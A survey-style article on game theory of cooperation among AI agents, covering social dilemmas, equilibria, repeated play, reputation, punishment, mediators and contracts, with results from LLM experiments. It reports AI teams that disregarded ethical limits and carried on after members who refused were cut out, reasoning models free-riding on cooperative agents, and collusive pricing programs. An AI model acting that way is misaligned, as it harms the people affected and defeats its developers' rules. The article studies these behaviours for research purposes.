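# Cooperative equilibria among AI agents and the values that sustain coalitions

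## What makes cooperation among AI agents stable

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and other programs, with little human supervision. Most of today's agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can plan, write code and hold conversations. Agents that work for different people or firms trade with one another, share computers, and take on parts of the same job. Because their goals differ, an agent can often do better by leaving the work of a joint project to the others. Cooperation is stable if no agent or group of agents gains by breaking away.

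The terms used here come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has *players* (here the agents), a set of actions for each player, and a *payoff* for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff measures *utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. Utility in this sense need not involve feelings or be selfish. A program that spends its whole budget on flood relief also has a utility function.

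### Two games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how language models cooperate, uses two games small enough to work through by hand. In the first, the *prisoner's dilemma*, agents A and B each start with 1 point and choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point, and the other agent gains 2. The table lists A's payoff first.

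| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, which means that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Moving from 1 each to 2 each would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, but neither agent can make that change alone.

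The second game, the *public goods game*, has three agents. Each holds 1 unit and can keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and all three agents then share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed therefore returns only half a unit to the agent that contributed it.

| Other agents who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the unit |
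|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.5 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
| None | 0.5 | 1 |

In every row, an agent gets 0.5 more by keeping its unit. If all three reason this way, they get 1 each, instead of the 1.5 each they would get if all contributed. A single free-rider gets 2, while the two agents who contribute get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed.

Both games are *social dilemmas*, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate. When recent language models are told to maximise their own points in a single round, they defect almost every time.

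Kinder agents might escape the dilemma, but only because they would be playing a different game. If A cares about B's points more than half as much as about its own, cooperating is A's best choice whatever B does, and the numbers in the first table are no longer A's payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's utility function covers everything the agent cares about; otherwise, the games would not be dilemmas.

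### Equilibrium, and threats worth carrying out

The standard test of stability is the *Nash equilibrium*. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines it, under the name "equilibrium point", as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if strategies can include chance, such as cooperating with probability one third. The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the only Nash equilibrium is the one where everybody defects. The agents would like a *cooperative equilibrium*, one that they all prefer to the outcome in which nobody cooperates, but neither game has one as it stands.

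Talking beforehand does not make cooperation stable. If A believes B's promise to cooperate, A gains by defecting, and B knows it. Game theorists call such promises *cheap talk*. Letting B move second, after seeing what A did, does not help either. If A cooperates, B gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so A expects B to defect and defects too.

A Nash equilibrium can also rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose B demands 1 point from A and threatens to wreck a server they share if A refuses. Wrecking it would make A lose 3 points and B lose 2. It is a Nash equilibrium for A to give up the point and for B to plan to wreck the server if A refuses, because A loses less by complying and B never has to act on the threat. But if A did refuse, B would leave the server alone rather than lose 2 points. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats. It is a Nash equilibrium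 in which the players' strategies are also in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach, so their threats and promises would still be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. Cooperation usually depends on what happens to defectors, so this stricter test is the right one for it.

### Two meanings of "cooperative"

In ordinary speech, and in most writing about AI, "cooperative" describes behaviour that benefits all the parties. In game theory, it also names a branch of the subject. In a cooperative game, as Nash put it, the players can communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". In a non-cooperative game, each player acts independently, and an agreement lasts only if keeping it is in each player's interest. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) admit in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this terminology is confusing, because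 research on how AI agents come to cooperate draws mainly on *non-cooperative* game theory.

Nash connected cooperative and non-cooperative game theory by proposing to treat each step of a negotiation as a move in a larger non-cooperative game and to solve that game instead. This approach is useful for examining agreements among AI agents. If an agreement looks binding, something must enforce it, perhaps a court or a platform that holds deposits, and one can ask whether the enforcer has a reason to do so.

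(Cooperation in the everyday sense is not always good news, either. When the pricing programs of rival firms cooperate with one another, customers pay more.)

### Three questions about an agreement

Whether an agreement among several agents will last depends on the answers to three questions. One example can illustrate all three. Agents A, B and C earn 6 if they work together and can divide the money as they like. A and B could earn 5 without C. Any other pair earns 2, and an agent alone earns 1.

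*Does one agent gain by deviating?* Suppose the three agree to split the 6 equally. An agent that leaves gives up its share of 2 and earns 1, so no agent leaves alone. An agent might instead stay in the group and shirk, as the free-rider does in the public goods game. Then only a change to the interaction can make working worthwhile for that agent. The best-known changes are repeated dealings and contracts.

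*Does a group gain by leaving?* The equal split fails this test because A and B together receive 4 from it and could earn 5 on their own. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, since it requires only that no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. To keep A and B in, the agreement has to give them at least 5 between them, which leaves C with 1, and C can do no better alone. Game theorists call the set of divisions under which no subgroup could do better on its own the *core*.

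*Can the members agree on a division?* A and B must share 5, and any split that gives each at least 1 passes both earlier tests, so stability doesn't determine which split they choose. A would like to take 4 and leave B with 1, while B would like the reverse. If each holds out for its preferred split, they may fail to agree and get only 1 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out a similar problem where there is no money to divide. In a game with several good equilibria, each player may choose its strategy from the equilibrium it slightly prefers, and the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

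### Nearly aligned agents and a bad outcome

AI developers try to build agents that are *aligned*, meaning that their goals match those of the people they serve. If every agent wanted what humanity wants, they would have nothing to fight over and would not need other ways to sustain cooperation. But Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which the agents want very nearly the right thing and the outcome is as bad as it can be.

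Two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service as a whole is only as good as the weaker part. People care about overall quality and nothing else. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a small extra: a bonus of 4 if its own part is the lower one, or 2 if the two parts are equal. (The bonus might stand for the effort saved.)

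If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 6 plus the full bonus, for a total of 10, while the other gets 6. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. An agent can gain by dropping one level in this way until both reach 0, where each gets 2 and would get 0 by raising its quality alone. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, ordinary learning methods in which each agent improves its own payoff by trial and error would also end up there.

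This game, known as the Traveler's Dilemma, is not quite a social dilemma as defined above, since an agent's best choice depends on the other's: against a 7 the best reply is 6, not 0. It adds the unravelling, but how much this shows about near-perfect alignment depends on the size of the bonus. A disagreement of 4 on a scale of 7 is hardly near-perfect alignment. But on a scale of 1,000 levels with the same bonus of 4, quality still falls all the way to 0, even though the agents' payoffs never differ from the human goal by more than 0.4% of the range. This happens only if each step down is smaller than half the bonus. With a bonus of 1 and steps of 1, agents no longer gain by undercutting, and 7 each is an equilibrium (as is every other equal pair, including 0 each). So near-alignment can be enough when quality comes in coarse steps, but if agents can lower it by tiny amounts, almost any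 bonus will cause the unravelling.

The example also works if each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people and the groups' interests conflict slightly. This version is probably more realistic, since agents already serve different customers.

There is experimental evidence that the good behaviour of single agents does not carry over to groups. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single models and to teams built from the same models. In each task, commercial success conflicted with ethical conduct. The teams did better commercially but followed the developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers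 excluded outright refusals. The agents in a team shared a goal, so none was defecting in the game-theoretic sense. Agents with a narrow sub-task overlooked the wider ethical limits, and when some members refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued the work. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out such conflicts, so the results cannot show how often they arise in ordinary use, but they do show a failure that better incentives alone would not fix.

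### How AI agents differ from textbook players

Conitzer and Oesterheld argue more broadly that advanced AI needs its own game theory. AI systems will interact more often and with more at stake, and game theory is the natural tool for analysing agents with separate objectives, but it usually models players that resemble humans or firms. Economists also usually use it to predict behaviour, which requires a full picture of the possible equilibria, whereas people who build agents need to get them all to the same good equilibrium.

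Software can be copied, so two customers may each send a copy of the same agent to negotiate. An agent that faces its own copy can expect the copy to make the same choice. Philosophers have long disputed whether that is a reason to cooperate.

Agents may also be able to read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how two programs that can do this can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the standard analysis predicts defection. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Nash equilibrium was developed without such transparency in mind and may matter less where agents have it. For now, this is mostly theoretical. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 30 widely used agents were fully closed source. Access would not be enough anyway, because the hundreds of billions of numbers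 inside a language model do not reveal its goals the way a ten-line program does.

Programs can also exchange offers far faster than people can, which makes agreements easy to reach but leaves people little time to step in when things go wrong. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time, and high-frequency trading programs played a major role.

Finally, many agents share an underlying model. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Agents from different firms may therefore be nearly identical. This could help them predict one another, but it could also lead them all to make the same mistake at once.

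Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, add that an AI agent may be able to influence its own memory, such as by not recording something, and that its preferences may change in the middle of a game. They also doubt that today's agents closely fit the textbook model. Some experiments find that language models choose as if they were maximising a utility function, but other work disputes that their preferences are stable, and developers cannot be sure what a trained model is pursuing. Small errors about what an agent is pursuing can have large effects once agents react to one another. In the two-agent service, a designer who thinks the bonus is 1 when it is 3 will expect that the highest quality can last, but will get a quality of 0.

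## Repeated dealings and reputation in groups

An agent that will deal with the same partners again may lose more by defecting than it gains. That loss depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that the interaction goes on for another round. After the current round, the interaction lasts δ/(1 − δ) more rounds on average, which is one round if δ is 0.5 and four if δ is 0.8. An agent that cares less about later payoffs than about present ones behaves as if δ were lower, so δ can also represent patience.

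### Tit-for-tat and grim trigger

An agent that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. The strategy became famous after it did especially well in computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. An agent that plays *grim trigger* cooperates until somebody defects, then defects in every later round.

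In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against grim trigger gets 3 instead of 2 now, and 1 instead of 2 in every later round. It gains 1 once and loses 1 in each further round, so it gains nothing overall if the expected number of further rounds is at least one, which requires a δ of at least 0.5. Its partner also has reason to carry out the threat, because an agent that expects the other to defect does best by defecting too. Both agents playing grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium.

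Tit-for-tat deters defection at the same δ, but its threat is less credible. Suppose A defects once by mistake. If B retaliates and both then keep to tit-for-tat, they take turns exploiting each other, and B gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If B forgives the mistake, it gets 2 every round. When δ is above 0.5, B does better by forgiving, so the retaliation meant to deter A isn't in B's interest.

### The folk theorem

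Grim trigger is a special case of a more general result, which game theorists call the *folk theorem* because they knew it before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the version relevant here, which is for subgame perfect equilibrium. A player's *minimax* payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. For any combination of average payoffs that the players can produce and that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff, some subgame perfect equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game has those payoffs if the players are patient enough. In the three-agent public goods game, the minimax payoff is 1, since an agent can always keep its unit.

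The theorem assumes that players are patient, that everyone can see what everyone did, and that there is no known last round. With three or more players, it also needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward some players without rewarding the others. If two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, both defect in it because they have no future to protect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

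People still often cooperate in long games with a known end. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss one explanation. If each player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is not a pure payoff maximiser, then for most of the game each has reason to keep up a reputation for not being one. AI agents are usually uncertain about one another too, so a fixed end date need not prevent them from cooperating.

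The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones, so repetition makes good cooperation possible, but the agents still have to settle on it. If everyone expects everyone else to defect forever, nobody gains by contributing, so universal defection is still an equilibrium. Unfair arrangements can last too. Suppose agents A, B and C all contribute in half of the rounds, and in the other half A keeps its unit while B and C contribute. A averages 1.75, and B and C average 1.25 each. Patient agents in B's or C's position will accept this if the alternative is a collapse to 1 each.

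### How patient a group has to be

The same comparison of gain and loss gives the condition for grim trigger in a group. In the public goods game, *n* agents can contribute to a pool, which is multiplied by *r*, where 1 < *r* < *n*.

- If everyone contributes, each agent gets *r* per round.
- An agent that keeps its unit while the others contribute saves 1 but loses its share of what its own unit would have produced, *r*/*n*. It gains 1 − *r*/*n*.
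- From the next round on nobody contributes and each agent gets 1, so the agent that defected loses *r* − 1 per round.

Defection doesn't pay if 1 − *r*/*n* is at most (*r* − 1) × δ/(1 − δ). Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (*n* − *r*) / (*r*(*n* − 1)).

What happens to this threshold as the group grows depends on what happens to *r*.

| Number of agents | Threshold with *r* fixed at 1.5 | Threshold with the return per contribution fixed at 0.5 |
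|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Group size alone does not decide whether a group can cooperate. With a fixed multiplier of 1.5, each contribution yields the same total however many agents share it, so an agent in a larger group gets less back from its own unit, and the threshold rises towards a limit of 1/*r*, or 0.67. Agents who split the proceeds of a joint job are in roughly this position. In the last column, each contribution returns 0.5 to every member regardless of group size, as when one agent repairs a security hole in software that they all use. The temptation to defect then stays at 0.5 while the value of cooperation grows with each new member, so the threshold falls as 1/(*n* − 1).

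### Errors and collective punishment

The calculation assumes that agents never misread each other's actions. Such errors put large groups at a disadvantage. Suppose the group misreads each action 1% of the time. A round then passes without a false alarm 97% of the time with 3 agents (0.99 cubed), but only 37% of the time with 100. Under grim trigger, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. On average, that would happen in about the 34th round in the small group and in the first or second round in the large one.

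Errors also weaken the incentive to contribute, since an agent has less reason to protect cooperation that is about to collapse anyway. If everyone sees the same misreadings and *r* is 1.5, the threshold for δ rises only from 0.50 to 0.52 with 3 agents, but with 100 agents no value of δ is high enough.

A large group can be more tolerant, for instance by stopping cooperation only when at least five members seem to have defected in the same round. With 100 agents, false alarms then occur in 0.3% of rounds, but one agent's real defection raises the chance of punishment to only 1.8%. That risk deters defection only if δ is at least 0.996, which means the agents must expect more than 250 further rounds.

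Sometimes agents can see only the group's total, not individual actions. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to players who observe only an imperfect public signal of one another's actions. Its central condition is that one player's deviation must be statistically distinguishable from another's. A total alone fails this condition because a missing unit looks the same whichever agent kept it.

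The group can then punish a defector only by punishing everyone. Suppose ten agents have one unit each, and every unit contributed returns 0.5 to each agent. Full cooperation gives each of them 5. If one keeps its unit, it gets 5.5 and the other nine get 4.5. If the nine stop contributing, everyone falls to 1, so each of the nine gives up 3.5 per round to take 4.5 from the defector. They would rather agree to overlook the defection, and an agent that expects them to do so has little reason to contribute.

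### Reputation

When the members of a group know who did what, they can withhold help from a cheat and keep cooperating with one another. Under *direct reciprocity*, an agent helps those who have helped it, which requires that the same agents meet again. Under *indirect reciprocity*, it helps those who have helped others, so a cheat can lose the help of agents it has never met.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) analyses this with a repeated *donation game*. In each round, a donor can give up *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. Agents alternate between the two roles and no pair meets twice, so nobody can return a favour directly. Suppose donors help only recipients who have never refused to help. An agent that refuses keeps *c* now but misses out on *b* in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if δ is at least *c*/*b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, as in the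 prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is again 0.5.

Reputation can sustain cooperation only if others learn how donors behaved. When only the donor and the recipient see the donor's choice, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to help every time. If recipients can broadcast messages about donors, a cooperative equilibrium exists at the same threshold of *c*/*b*, but there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and nobody helps.

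Zhu and colleagues also tried this with language models. Refusing to help is the rational choice when there is no gossip, and in that condition DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, while GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time. Gossip increased cooperation, and the agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. Free-form messages that included a judgement of the donor worked better than a simple good-or-bad label.

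A simple label might not be enough, because an agent that refuses to help a known cheat gets the same bad mark as the cheat, and others may then refuse to help it. More elaborate rules excuse a refusal if the recipient deserved it, but to apply them an agent has to know the recipient's history as well as the donor's. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of the best-known rules of this kind become unstable when each agent makes its own noisy observations and agents come to disagree about who is in good standing.

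Current models seem to have trouble using reputation. Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation sustained much less cooperation than repeated play with the same partner, and that models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this may be because the models received records of past play but had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting them.

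### Who pays for punishment

Agents can also punish individual defectors. In the usual model, which *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) adopts, a punisher gives up some of its own payoff to reduce each defector's payoff by more. The penalty falls only on defectors, but it creates a new dilemma, because everyone gains if a defector reforms while only the punisher bears the loss. An agent that contributes but leaves the punishing to others is a *second-order free-rider*.

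*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven language model agents play a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool with a multiplier of 1.6. Agents also chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding others. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. The game reshuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so agents could not build personal reputations.

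If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4. Spending six tokens on punishing it cancels that gain. If the cheat then contributes in full, each of the others gets about 4.6 tokens more per round, so even a lone punisher would recover its 6 tokens within two rounds, though it would do better if another agent paid for the punishment.

Threatening to punish those who fail to punish raises the same problem again, since someone has to carry out that threat too. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the endless sequence of threats that results. They point out that each punishment may have to be harsher than the last, which is not always possible when players discount the future. Their proof for three or more players avoids this sequence by rewarding those who carry out a punishment.

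Language models tend to avoid punishing. In the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models all punished less often than they rewarded, between 0 and 0.88 times for every reward. In 30 runs in which agents deliberated about a constitution for their group, *Internal vs. External* (2026) found no proposal that members should bear a cost to punish one another. Every penalty the agents proposed was for a central authority to administer. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents who shared a fishery readily drafted laws to expel members, including laws that would have saved the group, but almost never passed them.

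Rewarding leaves the group's total unchanged because it only moves tokens from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment reduces the total by four. But rewarding every contributor requires spending tokens in every round, whereas a credible threat of punishment requires no spending as long as everyone complies.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues released GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents live off a shared resource such as a lake of fish. Under the rules described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can keep fishing for all 12 rounds if they take 10 units each, but they empty the lake in the first round if they take 20 each. Only a small fraction of the models of the time sustained the resource.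 According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the others failed because they could not reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

The next studies found that *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated less than conventional models, although that diagnosis had suggested better reasoning would help. In the game with sanctions, Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as the human players (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Agents in the o1-mini groups earned 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if everyone had kept their tokens and sanctioned no one. Full cooperation without sanctions would have earned each agent 52.

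*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares conventional models with their reasoning counterparts in single-round games, with 100 trials for each.

| Models (conventional / reasoning) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
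| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

They then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but GPT-4o cooperated less and less, and the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall.

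These results are weaker evidence that reasoning makes agents selfish than they first appear. The effect was large in two model families, but Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without any extended reasoning. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated. Defection is the textbook answer in a single round. In a repeated game with four agents and a pool that doubles, grim trigger needs a δ of at least one third to sustain cooperation, and o1 had no information about whether δ was that high.

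Later work supports another interpretation, that reasoning makes models follow incentives more closely. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models refused to help when they had nothing to gain and helped when their reputation made it worthwhile, while conventional chat models sometimes helped at a loss. This difference may be shrinking, since the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single-round games with or without reasoning. However, following incentives does not guarantee cooperation when universal defection is also an equilibrium. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews research in which some capable models fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by doing so.

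Other models hardly respond to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested five current models of the kind firms might use to run many agents at once. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool missed a target of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a known probability. The group does best if nobody contributes when that probability is below one half, and if it hits the target exactly, for example with 20 units each, when the probability is higher. Four of the five models gave close to 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though every unit contributed was then wasted.

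When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed much less at zero risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then adjusted its contribution to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. A very cautious player might reasonably contribute its share even at 10%. Several models correctly identified the choice with the higher payoff when asked separately, but did not act on it.

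Fixed habits of this kind often fail when different models play together. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target because each member gave exactly its share. When one member was replaced with Qwen3-235B, which usually gives nothing in the last round, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B as a member.

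Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports a similar rigidity in the older Qwen 2.5 models. Over ten rounds of a four-player public goods game, human contributions start at about half of the endowment and decline, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but they did not defect in a round marked as the last. Teo concludes that the models recall how to play a type of game rather than work it out. This may not hold for models in general, since Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models that found last-round defection.

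Group size mattered in the largest of these experiments. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies as computer programs, with instructions to make half of the strategies selfish and half serve the group. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256, and could see only how many others had cooperated. In the public goods game, cooperation among the programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini lasted until the share of group-minded programs fell to about 40%, then collapsed. Those by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did fairly well even when all were selfish. But when the game involved a shared resource that regrows, Gemini's programs did well in groups of 4 and badly in groups of 64, where even an entirely group-minded group achieved only half of the possible gains. Group-minded programs by the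 other two models did well at every size.

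## Mediators and contracts

Repetition and reputation sustain cooperation only among agents that expect to meet again or expect others to hear how they behaved. Mediators and contracts can sustain it in a single encounter, but both need someone outside the game, either to choose actions on the agents' behalf or to enforce the contract.

### Delegating to a mediator

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a *mediator* as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play for them, but cannot force them to take part. It plays for those who agree by following a fixed rule. With a public mediator, the agents know this rule in advance.

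1. The mediator announces what it will do for the agents that delegate, depending on who else delegates.
2. Each agent either delegates or chooses its own action, without knowing what the others have decided.
3. The mediator acts for the agents that delegated, and the rest act for themselves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule for the mediator is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. The option to delegate adds a row and a column to the original payoff table.

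| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If B acts for itself, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same payoff as if it had defected. Delegating therefore *weakly dominates* defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses the term *mediated equilibrium* for a rule that makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediated equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff.

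Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to change. A third party with money could remove this problem. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) describes a sponsor that only makes credible promises to pay, and reports that such a sponsor can make any Nash equilibrium the dominant choice without ever having to pay. Here it could promise 1 point to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating would then be strictly better whatever the other agent did, so both would delegate and the sponsor would owe nothing. This doesn't work in the original game, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and the sponsor would have to pay for it.

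Mediators can also protect an agreement against groups that leave together. According to Tennenholtz, a mediator in a symmetric game with *n* agents can achieve the highest total payoff and withstand departures by groups of up to *k* agents whenever *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*) divides *n*. A mediator for six agents can therefore withstand departures by groups of up to three, but with seven agents there may be no rule that withstands even departures by pairs.

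A rule that cooperates only if everyone delegates is fragile in large groups. In the ten-agent public goods game described earlier, where each contribution returns 0.5 to every agent, a single agent not delegating would reduce everyone's payoff from 5 to 1. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues propose a less strict rule in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021). Their mediator acts as soon as two agents delegate, and maximises the delegating agents' total payoff, provided none of them gets less than if nobody had delegated.

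In the ten-agent game, nine delegating agents would then still get 4.5 each. But the outsider would get 5.5, more than the 5 it could get by joining, so other agents would leave as well. Agents would keep leaving until only three still delegated, because two contributors would gain nothing by contributing. Those three would get 1.5 each and the seven outsiders 2.5 each. That is better than universal defection, but far below the 5 each that the stricter rule makes possible.

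### Payments that depend on actions

Under a contract, agents still choose their own actions, but the contract changes the payoff of each action. Suppose A and B agree that an agent that defects must give the other 2 points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation strictly dominant. If both cooperate, neither agent pays.

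Contracts can also help where no mediator could. Suppose A can either earn 1 for itself or do a job that earns B 10 and A nothing. A mediator can't offer A anything better than 1, but if B agrees to pay 5 for the job, both end up with 5.

A mediator works only if agents trust it to follow its rule and cannot act independently of it once they have delegated to it. For a software agent, delegating might mean handing over control of an account. A contract requires somebody who can observe what each agent did and collect the payment, perhaps from a deposit. Contracts also require *transferable payoffs*, meaning that what one agent gives up is worth about as much to the other. Tewolde and colleagues give the counterexample of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone who receives it. Agents with very different goals can pay each other only if both can use the same resource,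 such as money or computing time.

Agent markets do not yet have all of this in place. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues for deliberately designing the infrastructure for trust and accountability rather than letting such markets emerge on their own.

### Why one-sided promises can fail

Agents may need a joint contract because individual promises to pay each other for cooperating can fail. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that this can happen even when the promises are binding and cost nothing to make, and everyone knows all the payoffs. In the paper's example, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4.

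Suppose two players, A and B, each promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither can then do better than contribute, and if both do, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. But if B still offers 2, A can do better by instead offering B 1.1 for every contribution that *either* of them makes.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

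A has made its own contribution so expensive that B can be sure A will not contribute. B then contributes alone, because it gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 otherwise. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total payoff falls from 4 to 3. B has the same incentive to deviate, so the original pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

Jackson and Wilkie derive a general test from what they call a player's *solo payoff*, the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. With two players, an outcome can last only if it gives each at least its solo payoff. In this game both solo payoffs are 3, but the players can produce only 4 in total, so no outcome can give both their solo payoffs. In a different game, mutual contribution might pay 3 each and mutual refusal 1 each, with a lone contributor getting 0 and the other player 4. The solo payoffs would still be 3, but one-sided promises would sustain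 mutual contribution.

The result therefore depends on the exact payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used in the earlier tables, the solo payoff equals the mutual cooperation payoff of 2, so promises are just enough to sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that unilateral payments will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Promises of payment work better with three or more players. An agent can commit itself to cooperating by promising a large sum to each of the others if it defects. With two players, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising the same sum back. With three, a player that wants to cancel it has to refund both payments but receives only one. Jackson and Wilkie prove that promises can then support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. However, their proof covers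 only players who deviate alone. If all the others act together, they can again cancel one player's commitment.

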